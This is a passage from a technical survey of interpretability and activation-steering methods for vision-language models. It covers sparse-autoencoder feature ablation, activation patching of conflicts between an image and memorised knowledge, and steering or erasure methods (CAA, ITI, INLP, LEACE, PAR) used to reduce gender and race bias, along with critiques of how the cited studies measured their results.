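| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Age | 95.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 94.9 |
| Race | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 55.8 |

The age and race features pass the comparison with random features, but the gender features don't. The unmodified model's gender skew was 18.8 or 21.9, depending on the table, and switching off the gender features lowered it by only 0.2 more than switching off random ones. On these figures, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing part of the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, whichever features are off, although An and colleagues describe the gender features as specific to gender.

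A reconstruction loses detail, and this loss may make the model rank people more evenly simply because it ranks them less well. On ImageNette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at α = 0.6 and to 59.1% when the reconstruction replaced the activation completely. The experiment lacked a control that used the reconstruction with every feature left on.

The gender features in the text encoder look more promising, because switching them off lowered gender skew and barely changed age skew.

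Most of the gender information also remains in the image vectors. A classifier predicted gender with 95.9% accuracy from the original activations and 95.2% from the mixed ones.

### LLaVA and InternVL2

An and colleagues also applied the method to the image encoders of two generative VLMs. They asked yes-or-no questions about a person's likely occupation, traits or skills, and counted how many prompts got significantly different answers for men and women. MME, MMMU and SEED-Bench-2 are tests of general ability. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

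| Weight of the reconstruction (α) | Prompts with a gender gap | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 1,440 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1,454 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 1,152 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

At 0.6, LLaVA loses little general ability, but the gain is uneven. For occupations, the share of prompts with a gap fell only from 35% to 32.5%, a drop that would be one prompt out of 40.

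InternVL2-8B improved more, with 40 to 50% fewer gaps at the same setting. Its MME score fell from 2,184 to 2,095, mostly on the reasoning questions, and its MMMU score fell from 0.43 to 0.39. An and colleagues add that the model's answers became more uniform across prompts, which could by itself shrink the gaps between men and women.

They also tested InternVL2 on ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that the picture doesn't give enough information. With the gender features off, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. Switching off the age features instead gave the same two results to within 0.1 points. As with CLIP, the reconstruction may account for most of the gain, since losing detail about the people in a picture could make the model answer more often that it can't tell. An and colleagues report no test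 with random features for either generative model.

### Whether features separate cleanly

DeBiasLens assumes that a few features contain a social attribute and little else, and An and colleagues list this among its limitations. Even if each feature stands for one thing, their directions can overlap. If f₁ and f₂ are the directions of two features, each of length 1, and z₁ is the activity of the first, then switching off the first changes the activation along f₂ as well:

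change along f₂ = −z₁ × (f₁ · f₂)

This is zero only if the directions are perpendicular.

In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) trained an SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B to test the effect of changing two sets of features together. One set responded to pattern puzzles, and the other distinguished reasoning questions from captioning. Doubling the first set raised accuracy on a synthetic test by 0.4 percentage points and changed 11% of the answers. Changing both sets lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and changed 15% of the answers. On NLVR2, which asks about pairs of photographs, changing the first set raised accuracy by 2.5 points, while changing both lowered it by 6.3. The average directions of the two sets had a cosine similarity of −0.33, so they point in partly opposite directions.

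Zhou concludes that the sets interfere, but he strengthened the first set, multiplying it by 2, and weakened the combined set, multiplying it by 0.5, to keep the total size of the change equal. Weakening useful features could lower accuracy without any interference. When he shuffled which features belonged to the sets, the combined change still altered 14.7% of answers, the same share as before, although accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. A fairer test would strengthen each set separately and then both together, all by the same factor.

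The overlap in direction is better supported, and it is relevant to bias even though none of these features is demographic. Zhou warns that steering a harmless feature such as "person" could strengthen a gender or racial stereotype associated with it.

An and colleagues' own results give more direct evidence that demographic features overlap. With the reconstruction at full weight, switching off the age features instead of random ones lowered gender skew from 10.6 to 9.2 but raised racial skew from 57.6 to 63.0. They attribute the drop in gender skew to the age features themselves, because ten of the 25 they examined responded mainly to one gender. At α = 0.6, racial skew fell slightly instead of rising, so the side effects of switching off a feature depend on the strength of the intervention as well as on the feature.

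## Locating a preference for memorised knowledge over the image

A vision-language model will often answer "two" when asked how many ears a rabbit has in a picture where it has four. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures like this. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the models' errors on the edited pictures, 77% gave the usual number. All the models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open-weight models raised their accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points.

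Models gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64 to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22 to 36%). Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to trigger the memorised answer.

This kind of bias suits activation patching because each picture has a right answer and the likely wrong answer is known in advance. A researcher can track the difference between the two answers' logits, such as "four" minus "two", through the network. To contrast the image with memory, the researcher can keep a picture of a blue strawberry and change the question from what colour this strawberry is to what colour strawberries usually are, or keep the question and swap the blue strawberry for a red one. Two 2026 studies chose differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

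### Changing the question

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues asked models different questions about the same picture. They tested five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families on 469 pictures of recoloured objects. When asked for an object's usual colour, the models were right more than 91% of the time if the picture showed that colour, but only 18 to 56% of the time if it showed another.

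Lietzow and colleagues kept the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, then patched the output of each attention head at the last token. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads had a noticeably larger effect than the rest, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Setting the heads that promoted the copied answer to zero changed 68 to 96% of the remembered answers to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. The researchers conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

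Repeating the search on unusual scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, turned up nearly all of the same heads. Ablating them changed 38 to 59% of the answers based on memorised knowledge and 4 to 14% of the other answers. This test used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

These heads may carry the instruction to use memory, since only the question differs between the two runs. A model that has lost the word "usually" would describe the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they also searched for heads by changing the picture. Ablating the heads they found that way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. In at least one model, following the image therefore also depends on particular heads, though less strongly than using memory does.

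The default also depends on the attribute, so a model can rely too much on the image for one question and too much on memory for another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested six models on 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge. The models leaned toward the image for colour (say, a blue strawberry) and size, but toward memory for counts (say, a rabbit with four ears), weights, and questions about place or time.

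In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues looked for heads that favour the image and heads that favour memorised knowledge. They showed LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 pictures such as a wolf howling at the sun, with the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". They measured how much each head contributed to the logits for "sun" (the image) and "moon" (memorised knowledge), and selected the 20 heads that most favoured each source.

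In LLaVA-NeXT, weakening the image heads' attention to the picture and strengthening the memory heads' attention to the text raised the share of remembered answers from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered that share to 16%. Applying the change to 100 random heads had little effect. Suppressing the image heads left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, so ordinary recognition doesn't depend on them.

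Hiding the parts of the picture that the image heads attended to most had a similar effect, and the share of remembered answers levelled off at around 80%. A model can therefore give the remembered answer just because the visual evidence against it is missing, at least when the sentence already suggests the usual ending.

### Changing the picture

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, kept the question and changed the picture. They ran each model on a blue banana and on a yellow one, then copied activations from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. They chose the layer by finding where the last token's vector begins to favour the colour in the picture. They did this in nine models with 100 pictures each, and counted how many answers changed from the pictured colour to the usual one. These are the counts for five of the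 models:

| Model | All tokens copied | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, copying every token changed 60 to 84% of answers, while copying only the last token changed 0 to 1%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching, the usual method in text-only models, fails in VLMs because visual information is spread across the image tokens.

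The result for all tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. Patching all tokens at any layer makes the model answer as it does for the yellow banana, so the 60 to 84% mostly counts the pictures for which the model's two answers already differed in the expected way before patching. No answer changed from "yellow" to "blue". Copying from a yellow banana should produce this result, though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat it as evidence of a one-way influence.

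The comparison between image and text tokens is more informative. It shows that at the chosen layer, the colour is still mostly in the image tokens and has not reached the last token in a form that settles the answer. It must have reached the last token by the final layer. Lietzow and colleagues patched the last token at every layer, including the late ones, and found large effects. The two results are compatible, and last-token patching can work in VLMs if the researcher tests late enough layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that the effect of swapped activations on the answer changes sharply in late layers.

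The depth at which a model begins to favour the pictured colour may also explain why image tokens alone recovered only 70% of the effect in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B. These two made the switch latest among the patched models, at 71% and 66% of the network's depth, and some colour information may have moved into the text tokens by then. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and note that it disappears in larger models, but the larger Qwen and InternVL models also begin to favour the pictured colour earlier.

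The tokens a model relies on also depend on the kind of question. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models recognize objects from the image tokens but work out spatial relations through the text tokens. When the researchers patched all layers, text tokens determined the answer about spatial relations in 98% of synthetic examples and 91% of natural ones.

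### Seen but not used

A model might say "yellow" because its vision encoder did not capture the blue. Li and colleagues tested this by redrawing pictures from the image tokens in the last layer of three models. They trained the drawing network only on ordinary photographs, so it had no examples of animals with the wrong number of legs. Human annotators still counted the edited number of legs in 93 to 98% of the drawings, although the models almost never answered correctly when asked how many legs there were. This is good evidence that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

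Nooralahzadeh and colleagues reached the same conclusion for colour. Their probes identified the pictured colour about equally well whether the model favoured that colour or the usual one. But their count of failures depends on the scoring method. InternVL2-8B failed on 42% of the pictures when judged by its final logits, but its error rate before steering was only 16% in their steering test on the same dataset. The model may therefore describe some of the "failed" pictures correctly.

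### Steering toward the image or toward memory

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, created the recoloured pictures that both 2026 patching studies used. They also built a steering vector from two questions about the same picture:

v = average activation for "this strawberry" − average activation for "most strawberries"

Adding v at the last token in several neighbouring layers pushes the model toward the image, and subtracting it pushes the model toward memory. They tested this on pictures where the model had used the wrong source. For colour, steering toward the image corrected 90 to 94% of these errors in three models, while steering toward memory corrected 46 to 57%. For questions about which object is bigger, steering toward the image corrected 67 to 86%, and steering toward memory corrected 28 to 52%. The difference for colour fits Lietzow and colleagues'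 finding that the model needs extra heads for memory to override the image.

Li and colleagues looked for a single direction that could replace an instruction such as "Ignore the image". They first fine-tuned each model to follow such instructions, because the original models rarely did. Patching the fine-tuned models then identified a narrow band of important layers, and in one of these the researchers trained a direction u of length 1. To steer the original model, they set the last token's activation h to a fixed value c along u:

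new h = h + (c − u · h) × u

One value of c selects the answer from the image, and another selects the answer from memory. A model gets credit for an image only if it gives the correct answer for both values of c.

| Method | Both answers correct |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 14.7% |
| Steering, no instruction | 37.7% |
| Random direction | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning, with instruction | 52.7% |

The gain from steering is larger than the rise from 14.7% to 37.7%, because a model given neither an instruction nor steering would score zero. It receives the same input both times, so it can't give two different answers. If the random-direction test also omitted the instruction, its baseline would be zero too, and the score of 5.9% wouldn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the random direction disrupted the model.

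Because they trained the direction u to change the answer, it may act through a pathway the original model doesn't normally use. So they claim only that u can control the model, not that the model was already using it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built their vector from pictures instead, subtracting the average activation for ordinary pictures from the average for recoloured ones. Adding this vector to every token raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points on 293 new pictures, and a version that used SAE features raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The largest gain, in InternVL2-8B, removed just under a quarter of the model's errors. They reported only the result from the best of five layers for each model, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

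In InternVL2-8B, steering worked best at layer 3 and did almost nothing at the layer where the last token begins to favour the picture. As with facts in GPT-J, the best place to change the decision was not where researchers could observe it. In the counting test, Alzahrani and colleagues got a similarly small gain by strengthening attention to the ears or legs being counted. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

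### When the prompt contradicts the image

A false statement in the prompt can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts the image. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, compares two models on pictures paired with text that contradicts them. LLaVA-v1.6's answers matched the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL's in 80.7%. Replacing MLP outputs in the layers where each model's answer becomes fixed changed 73.3% of Qwen's text-based answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The paper attributes this gap to a more concentrated mechanism in Qwen.

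However, the two percentages refer to very different sets of pictures. If every answer that didn't follow the image followed the text, the replacement changed about 14% of all of Qwen's answers and 21% of LLaVA's. Qwen's few text-based answers may also have been easy to change because they were only slightly more likely than the image-based ones.

Image preprocessing also contributes to the difference between the models. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL images in LLaVA's format and resized LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule. This changed how much the models relied on the image, even though the weights and prompts stayed the same.

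Findings about text that contradicts an image may not apply to memorised knowledge that contradicts it. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) controls both kinds of conflict with the same method but warns that their mechanisms may differ.

Some vision-language models accept most false statements about a picture. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) asked models whether plainly false statements, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear", were true. LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to 78% of them and Qwen-VL-chat to 75%. The figures for CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, were 12% and 8%, but these models had to choose the better of two captions, so they could not accept both.

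Thube tried to repair LLaVA's errors by copying in activations from a run in which the model had correctly rejected a false statement. This produced the right answer in about 23% of 420 trials. Thube locates the strongest effects in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA has no cross-attention layers, and the two layers the paper highlights, 7 and 8, are early in a 32-layer language model. The copied activations may also just carry the answer "false", so the repair is useful only if the model still accepts true statements when given the same activations.

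A model's tendency to agree with the question could distort tests of social bias. When Zhao and colleagues asked "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" about a picture of a man, a "yes" might have reflected this tendency rather than a stereotype.

### What carries over to social bias

None of these experiments measured whether models treat people differently by gender or race. Their methods transfer most easily to questions with a right answer, such as Monteiro Paes and colleagues' unambiguous pairs, where only one of two people is a doctor. If the woman is the doctor and the model picks the man, a stereotype may have overridden the visible evidence. A researcher could test whether the heads that support remembered colours also support that choice. Patching the text tokens as well as the image tokens would be worthwhile, because the answer is a position, "left" or "right".

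Steering the model toward the image may not help if both people shown are doctors. The image shows who looks like a man, and the model's memorised knowledge associates men with the job, so both contribute to the same biased choice, unlike with a blue banana, where they give different answers. Making the model rely more on the image could even give perceived gender more influence.

When there is no right answer, researchers also can't do as Lietzow and colleagues did and keep only the pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly. They would need a different measure too, because the flip rates used in these studies could miss a component that moves the logit difference slightly toward the man in every picture but rarely changes an answer.

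The signal for gender is probably harder to isolate than the colour of a banana, because it can come from a person's face, hair, clothes and build. Even a narrow conflict can involve many directions. *Prior Directions* (2026) examined cases where an outdated written cue misled models about where something was in a picture. A set of 32 directions captured only 50 to 64% of the resulting change in activations, so removing a single gender direction could leave much of a stereotype's effect in place.

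## Steering with a fixed direction

The simplest form of activation steering changes every input's activation along one fixed direction. To reduce a VLM's preference for male doctors, a researcher might find a direction in one layer that separates pictures of men from pictures of women, then shift activations along that direction or remove their component along it. The change is easy to adjust or switch off.

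### Finding a direction

Researchers most often use a difference of means. They record activations for two groups of inputs, average each group and subtract:

v = average activation for group A − average activation for group B

Every layer and token position gives a different candidate for v. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers choose among them by testing which one changes behaviour most clearly, or by using a statistic such as the similarity between candidates.

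The weights of a linear probe, which point in the direction that best separates the two groups, can also serve as v. A third option is to run the model on a single pair of inputs that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. This needs little data, but the vector also picks up anything peculiar to that pair. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of it.

Averaging works only if the pairs differ in similar ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that fixed vectors failed mainly because the differences within pairs pointed in inconsistent directions, not because they varied in size. This could be a problem for social biases, which probes separated less reliably than three other families of cognitive bias in the text-only models tested in *CogBias* (2026).

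### Shifting along a direction or projecting it out

If h is an activation, v a steering vector and u a direction of length 1, the two basic operations are

adding: new h = h + α × v

projecting out: new h = h − (u · h) × u

Suppose h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), so the first coordinate measures gender. Projecting out u gives (0, 4) and shrinks the length from 5 to 4. Subtracting one unit of u gives (2, 4).

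If a second person's activation is (−1, 4), projection again gives (0, 4), so the two people no longer differ. Subtraction gives (−2, 4), which is still four units from (2, 4). Adding or subtracting a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it can't bring men and women closer together in that layer. Any narrowing must come from how later layers respond. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the related criticism that addition doesn't adjust for how much of a behaviour is already present.

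Projection has its own drawbacks. Each projection shortens the activation, and according to *Shielded Representations* (2023), many in a row can shrink it toward zero. Projection also sets the activation's component along u to zero, which may be an unusual value. For example, if women average 5 along u and men average 1, zero is typical of neither group.

### Two methods that add a vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They gave a text-only model multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the opposite answer. If a is the activation at the answer letter, then

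v = average over questions of [a(answer with the behaviour) − a(opposite answer)]

new h = h + α × v

They applied the change in one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of a hallucinated answer rose from 0.54 to 0.78 with α = 1 and fell to 0.42 with α = −1. Larger values of α made the model's writing worse.

Activations at the answer letter always differ between "A" and "B", whatever the behaviour, so v will also encode the letter if the same letter always marks the behaviour. Similarly, if a researcher builds v from pictures of two doctors and the man always stands on the left, v will also encode "left".

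Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads,

new head output = head output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the head's direction, taken from either the probe or a difference of means, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ. The strength α is therefore in units of standard deviations, which makes it comparable between heads.

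ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a text-only model. Stronger steering made answers less helpful, partly because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Choosing heads by probe accuracy can also select heads that encode an attribute the model doesn't use.

### Two methods that erase an attribute

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeats the projection. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until no classifier beats guessing. For two groups,

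new h = Pₘ × … × P₂ × P₁ × h, with Pᵢ = I − wᵢwᵢᵀ

where wᵢ is the direction of the i-th classifier, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix.

After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

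That conclusion may reflect the procedure more than the vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference between the group means and got comparable protection against linear classifiers, with less disturbance to the rest of the space. *LEACE* (2023) explains why this is possible by proving that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean. With two groups, removing the one difference between their means is therefore enough.

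The LEACE formula is

new h = h − W⁺ × P × W × (h − m)

m is the average activation over everyone. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P selects the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE moves this part to its average instead of to zero. In the example, LEACE turns (3, 4) into (1, 4) if the two numbers are uncorrelated, the first has an average of 1, and only the first differs by gender. Of all transformations of this kind that equalise the group means, LEACE changes the activations least.

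INLP and LEACE prevent only linear classifiers from recovering gender. The later layers of a VLM are nonlinear, so they may still use gender information that remains.

### Where to steer, and how strongly

LLaVA's vision encoder does not receive the question, so steering it changes the image representation in the same way for every question, including those for which gender is relevant. An and colleagues accepted this when they switched off sparse-autoencoder features in the encoder. The projector in the original LLaVA is a single matrix, so adding v to its input is the same as adding the matrix times v to its output. In the language layers, a researcher can also steer the tokens of the question or the answer.

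Which tokens to steer depends on the layer. The patching experiments with recoloured objects suggest that steering the image tokens in a late layer could have little effect, because the model has already used the information in them.

A strength that works in one model may be useless in another. When Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered with vectors of length 1, they tried strengths of 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose activations are much shorter. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) avoids this by scaling the shift to the activation's own length:

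new h = h + α × (length of h) × v / (length of v)

For h = (3, 4), whose length is 5, α = −0.2 along (1, 0) subtracts exactly one unit.

A fixed vector also makes the same change at every chosen token. In *SteerVLM*, Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small module that uses two opposite prompts to compute a new change for each token and language layer. The module adds 0.14% to the model's parameter count. They tested it on topics and hallucination, not on social bias.

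### Directions taken from text

Many generative VLMs start from a language model trained only on text, and a direction found in that model can still steer the VLM after it has learned to process images. Gan and colleagues wrote sentences that each contained an anchor word for a visual concept, such as a spatial relation. They averaged the original language model's activations on the anchor words, subtracted its average activation on the other words, and added the resulting direction to the VLM's activations.

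They used 500 to 600 questions about spatial relations to choose the layer and strength, then tested on 150 others. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unsteered | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, equals 11 more correct answers. Steering the text tokens helped more than steering the image tokens, which fits the earlier patching result that models work out spatial relations through the text tokens. Steering with this kind of vector improved counting by at most 2.7 points.

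Steering at the same layer and strength raised accuracy on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt found. Much of that average comes from Idefics3, which rose from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple shapes.

In another test, Gan and colleagues added a "red" vector from a text-only model to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture. As they increased the vector's strength, PaliGemma2-10B's answer changed to orange and then to red. They take this as evidence that text and images share representations, but the vector may simply have made the word "red" more likely in the answer.

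None of these tasks involves social bias, and raising accuracy is a different goal from treating people equally. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues also took their gender direction from words, and subtracting it from Qwen2-VL's visual tokens changed the model's guesses about nurses. A direction from text avoids visual confounds such as clothing and background, but it may miss visual signs of gender that words capture poorly.

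### Removing mentions of protected attributes

Two early studies of steering in generative VLMs, both from 2024, tried to stop models from commenting on people's race, gender, age or body. In the first, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, steered LLaVA-1.5 in four steps:

1. They recorded activations while asking "What is the race of the person in the image" about 500 pictures from SocialCounterfactuals. For body type, they used a similar question and 1,000 pictures.
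2. They recorded activations for 2,000 ordinary instructions about images that did not mention the attribute.
3. They subtracted the two averages in each of the 32 language layers and picked the best of the 32 directions by hand, using five test examples.
4. They projected that direction out of the residual stream in every layer while the model wrote.

The model then answered open-ended prompts, such as to describe the image in detail or write a story about it. It generated 10,000 responses for each attribute on SocialCounterfactuals, and 5,480 on 1,096 COCO photographs with race annotations.

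Ratzlaff and colleagues counted mentions of the attribute in three ways. They searched for word pairs beginning with terms such as "black", checking the most frequent pairs by hand to exclude phrases unrelated to the attribute. They also asked GPT-4o to count mentions, and they used human labels to correct the automatic counts statistically. On the COCO photographs, mentions of race fell by 65% in the word-pair count, 57% in GPT-4o's count and 62% in the corrected count, though the last figure has a margin of error of 29 percentage points. The direction came from generated pictures, so these drops indicate that it transferred to real ones.

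As an accuracy check, GPT-4o judged whether each description matched its image. With steering, the share that matched rose from 70.5% to 71.8% on SocialCounterfactuals and fell from 64.5% to 64.3% on COCO. GPT-4o tended to answer "no" when a description contained details that were not in the image, so this check would probably miss descriptions that left too much out. There are signs that steering causes such omissions. When the prompt asked for five keywords about a person, steering made "coat" and "professional" less likely, as well as "Black" and "Asian".

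### Steering without contrast pairs

The second study, *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (2024), by the same group, covers two methods and adds a second model, Llama-3.2-Vision. The first method, PAR, is again a difference of means, this time from 256 generated images and 256 ordinary examples. The second, PARzero, needs only the image in question:

1. Run the model on the image and save the activations at layer 18.
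2. Calculate how to change the visual tokens so that words for the attribute become more likely, and take one small step in that direction.
3. Run the model again and subtract the saved activations from the new ones.
4. Project the resulting direction out of every language layer while the model answers.

The direction in PARzero is therefore fixed for one image but differs between images.

The researchers generated 1.8 million responses on SocialCounterfactuals, FACET and COCO. These are GPT-4o's counts of mentions per 1,000 responses on SocialCounterfactuals:

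| Model | Method | Age | Gender | Race | Body type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 771 | 1,103 | 235 | 329 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PAR | 365 | 842 | 46 | 158 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PARzero | 783 | 945 | 257 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2 | None | 869 | 1,641 | 437 | 259 |
| Llama-3.2 | PAR | 893 | 1,564 | 194 | 121 |
| Llama-3.2 | PARzero | 792 | 1,312 | 329 | 198 |

In LLaVA, PAR reduced mentions in all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, but in Llama it reduced them in six and increased them in three. PARzero worked better in Llama, where it reduced mentions in eight of the nine combinations, compared with only four in LLaVA. Ratzlaff and colleagues describe PARzero as an improvement in nearly all conditions, but GPT-4o's counts for LLaVA don't fit that description.

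The two ways of counting sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether steering helped. With PAR, Llama's mentions of gender on FACET rose from 2,169 to 2,800 by GPT-4o's count but fell from 329 to 120 when counted by word pairs.

The accuracy figures for LLaVA are the same as in the first study. A new test measured how often the model named the person's occupation, which is usually relevant. With PAR, LLaVA did so 13 to 30% less often on SocialCounterfactuals, and removing the race direction caused the largest drop. When Ratzlaff and colleagues asked for the occupation directly, the answers were about as good as before, so LLaVA could still recognize it.

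A model can stop mentioning race and still write more negatively about people of one race. To check for this, Ratzlaff and colleagues counted negative texts per 1,000 responses for each racial group in SocialCounterfactuals. In LLaVA, the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 20 to 14 with PAR and to 11 with PARzero, even though PARzero had hardly changed how often the model mentioned race. In Llama, PARzero reduced mentions of race, but the gap grew from 41 to 49. These changes may be noise, since there are no confidence intervals, but they give no reason to treat fewer mentions of race as a sign of equal treatment.

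### Why race needs more than one direction

One direction is enough to equalise the means of two groups, but k groups may need up to k − 1 directions. The five races in FOCUS may therefore need up to four, and the six in SocialCounterfactuals up to five.

Suppose three racial groups have average activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a researcher projects out the direction that separates the first group from the average of the other two. The three averages become (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0). A classifier can still tell the groups apart, and the second and third have barely moved closer together.

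Ratzlaff and colleagues could use one direction for race because they contrasted only two behaviors, answering a question about race and doing something else. Their direction concerns whether the output mentions race, not which race the model detects.

Steering with a single direction can reduce unequal treatment by race. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) built race vectors from counterfactual pairs, in a layer chosen by activation patching, and applied them to a different dataset. The effect of race on predictions fell significantly in seven of eight cases. The vectors that reduced this effect most also lowered accuracy the most, while vectors built from pairs written by a language model reduced it less, with little or no loss of accuracy.

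### Why equal treatment is a harder target

A researcher who wants fewer mentions of race can steer the model further in one direction until its writing gets worse. Equal treatment requires a logit difference of zero between the stereotyped choice and the alternative, and the shift needed to reach zero differs between occupations. Suppose the difference in favour of the stereotyped choice is 2.0 for doctors and 0.5 for librarians. A fixed shift of −1.0 only reduces the bias for doctors to 1.0, and it reverses the bias for librarians to −0.5.

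Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that existing steering methods struggle because fairness here requires equally likely outcomes. In one model they tested, CAA more than halved the overall stereotype gap, but the average gap per occupation grew.

Steering can also make a model look fairer by making it answer less often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, removed a direction based on stereotyped and unstereotyped answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, and tested it on questions about age. Stereotyped answers fell from 50.9% to 43.0% of all responses. But the model chose "unknown" more often, and among the questions it answered, the stereotyped share rose from 51.5% to 55.2%. The removed direction was almost perpendicular to the one that most affects the model's preference between the groups.

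Changes in how often the model answered explained more than half of the improvement in only 17% of the 99 combinations of models and settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering changed the preference but barely changed the answer rate. Researchers therefore need to report both the preference and the answer rate.

Erasing gender completely may not produce equal treatment if gender and occupation are correlated in the data. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and doctors, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the doctors are women. Suppose also that a layer represents every doctor as 0 and every nurse as 1. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. An eraser that equalises these averages but keeps some of the occupation signal has to give men and women in the same job different values. It could, for instance, lower every woman's value by 0.3 and raise every man's by 0.3. Both genders would then average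 0.5, but a female nurse would be at 0.7 and a male nurse at 1.3.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear signals whenever the attribute and the task are associated. In four vision models, they found that LEACE left attributes readable among images with the same task label. Their alternative removes the differences between group means within each task label. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2020, and in some experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation also avoids the conflict, which is a good reason to estimate gender directions from counterfactual pairs.

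## Steering methods designed for bias

A direction computed from averages separates men from women but doesn't ensure that a model chooses them equally often. Researchers can instead search for a change to the activations that makes the model do so. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), which they released in December 2025 and presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published Geodesic-Gated Spherical Steering (GGSS), which still uses averages to find its directions but changes some tokens more than others and keeps each activation's length.

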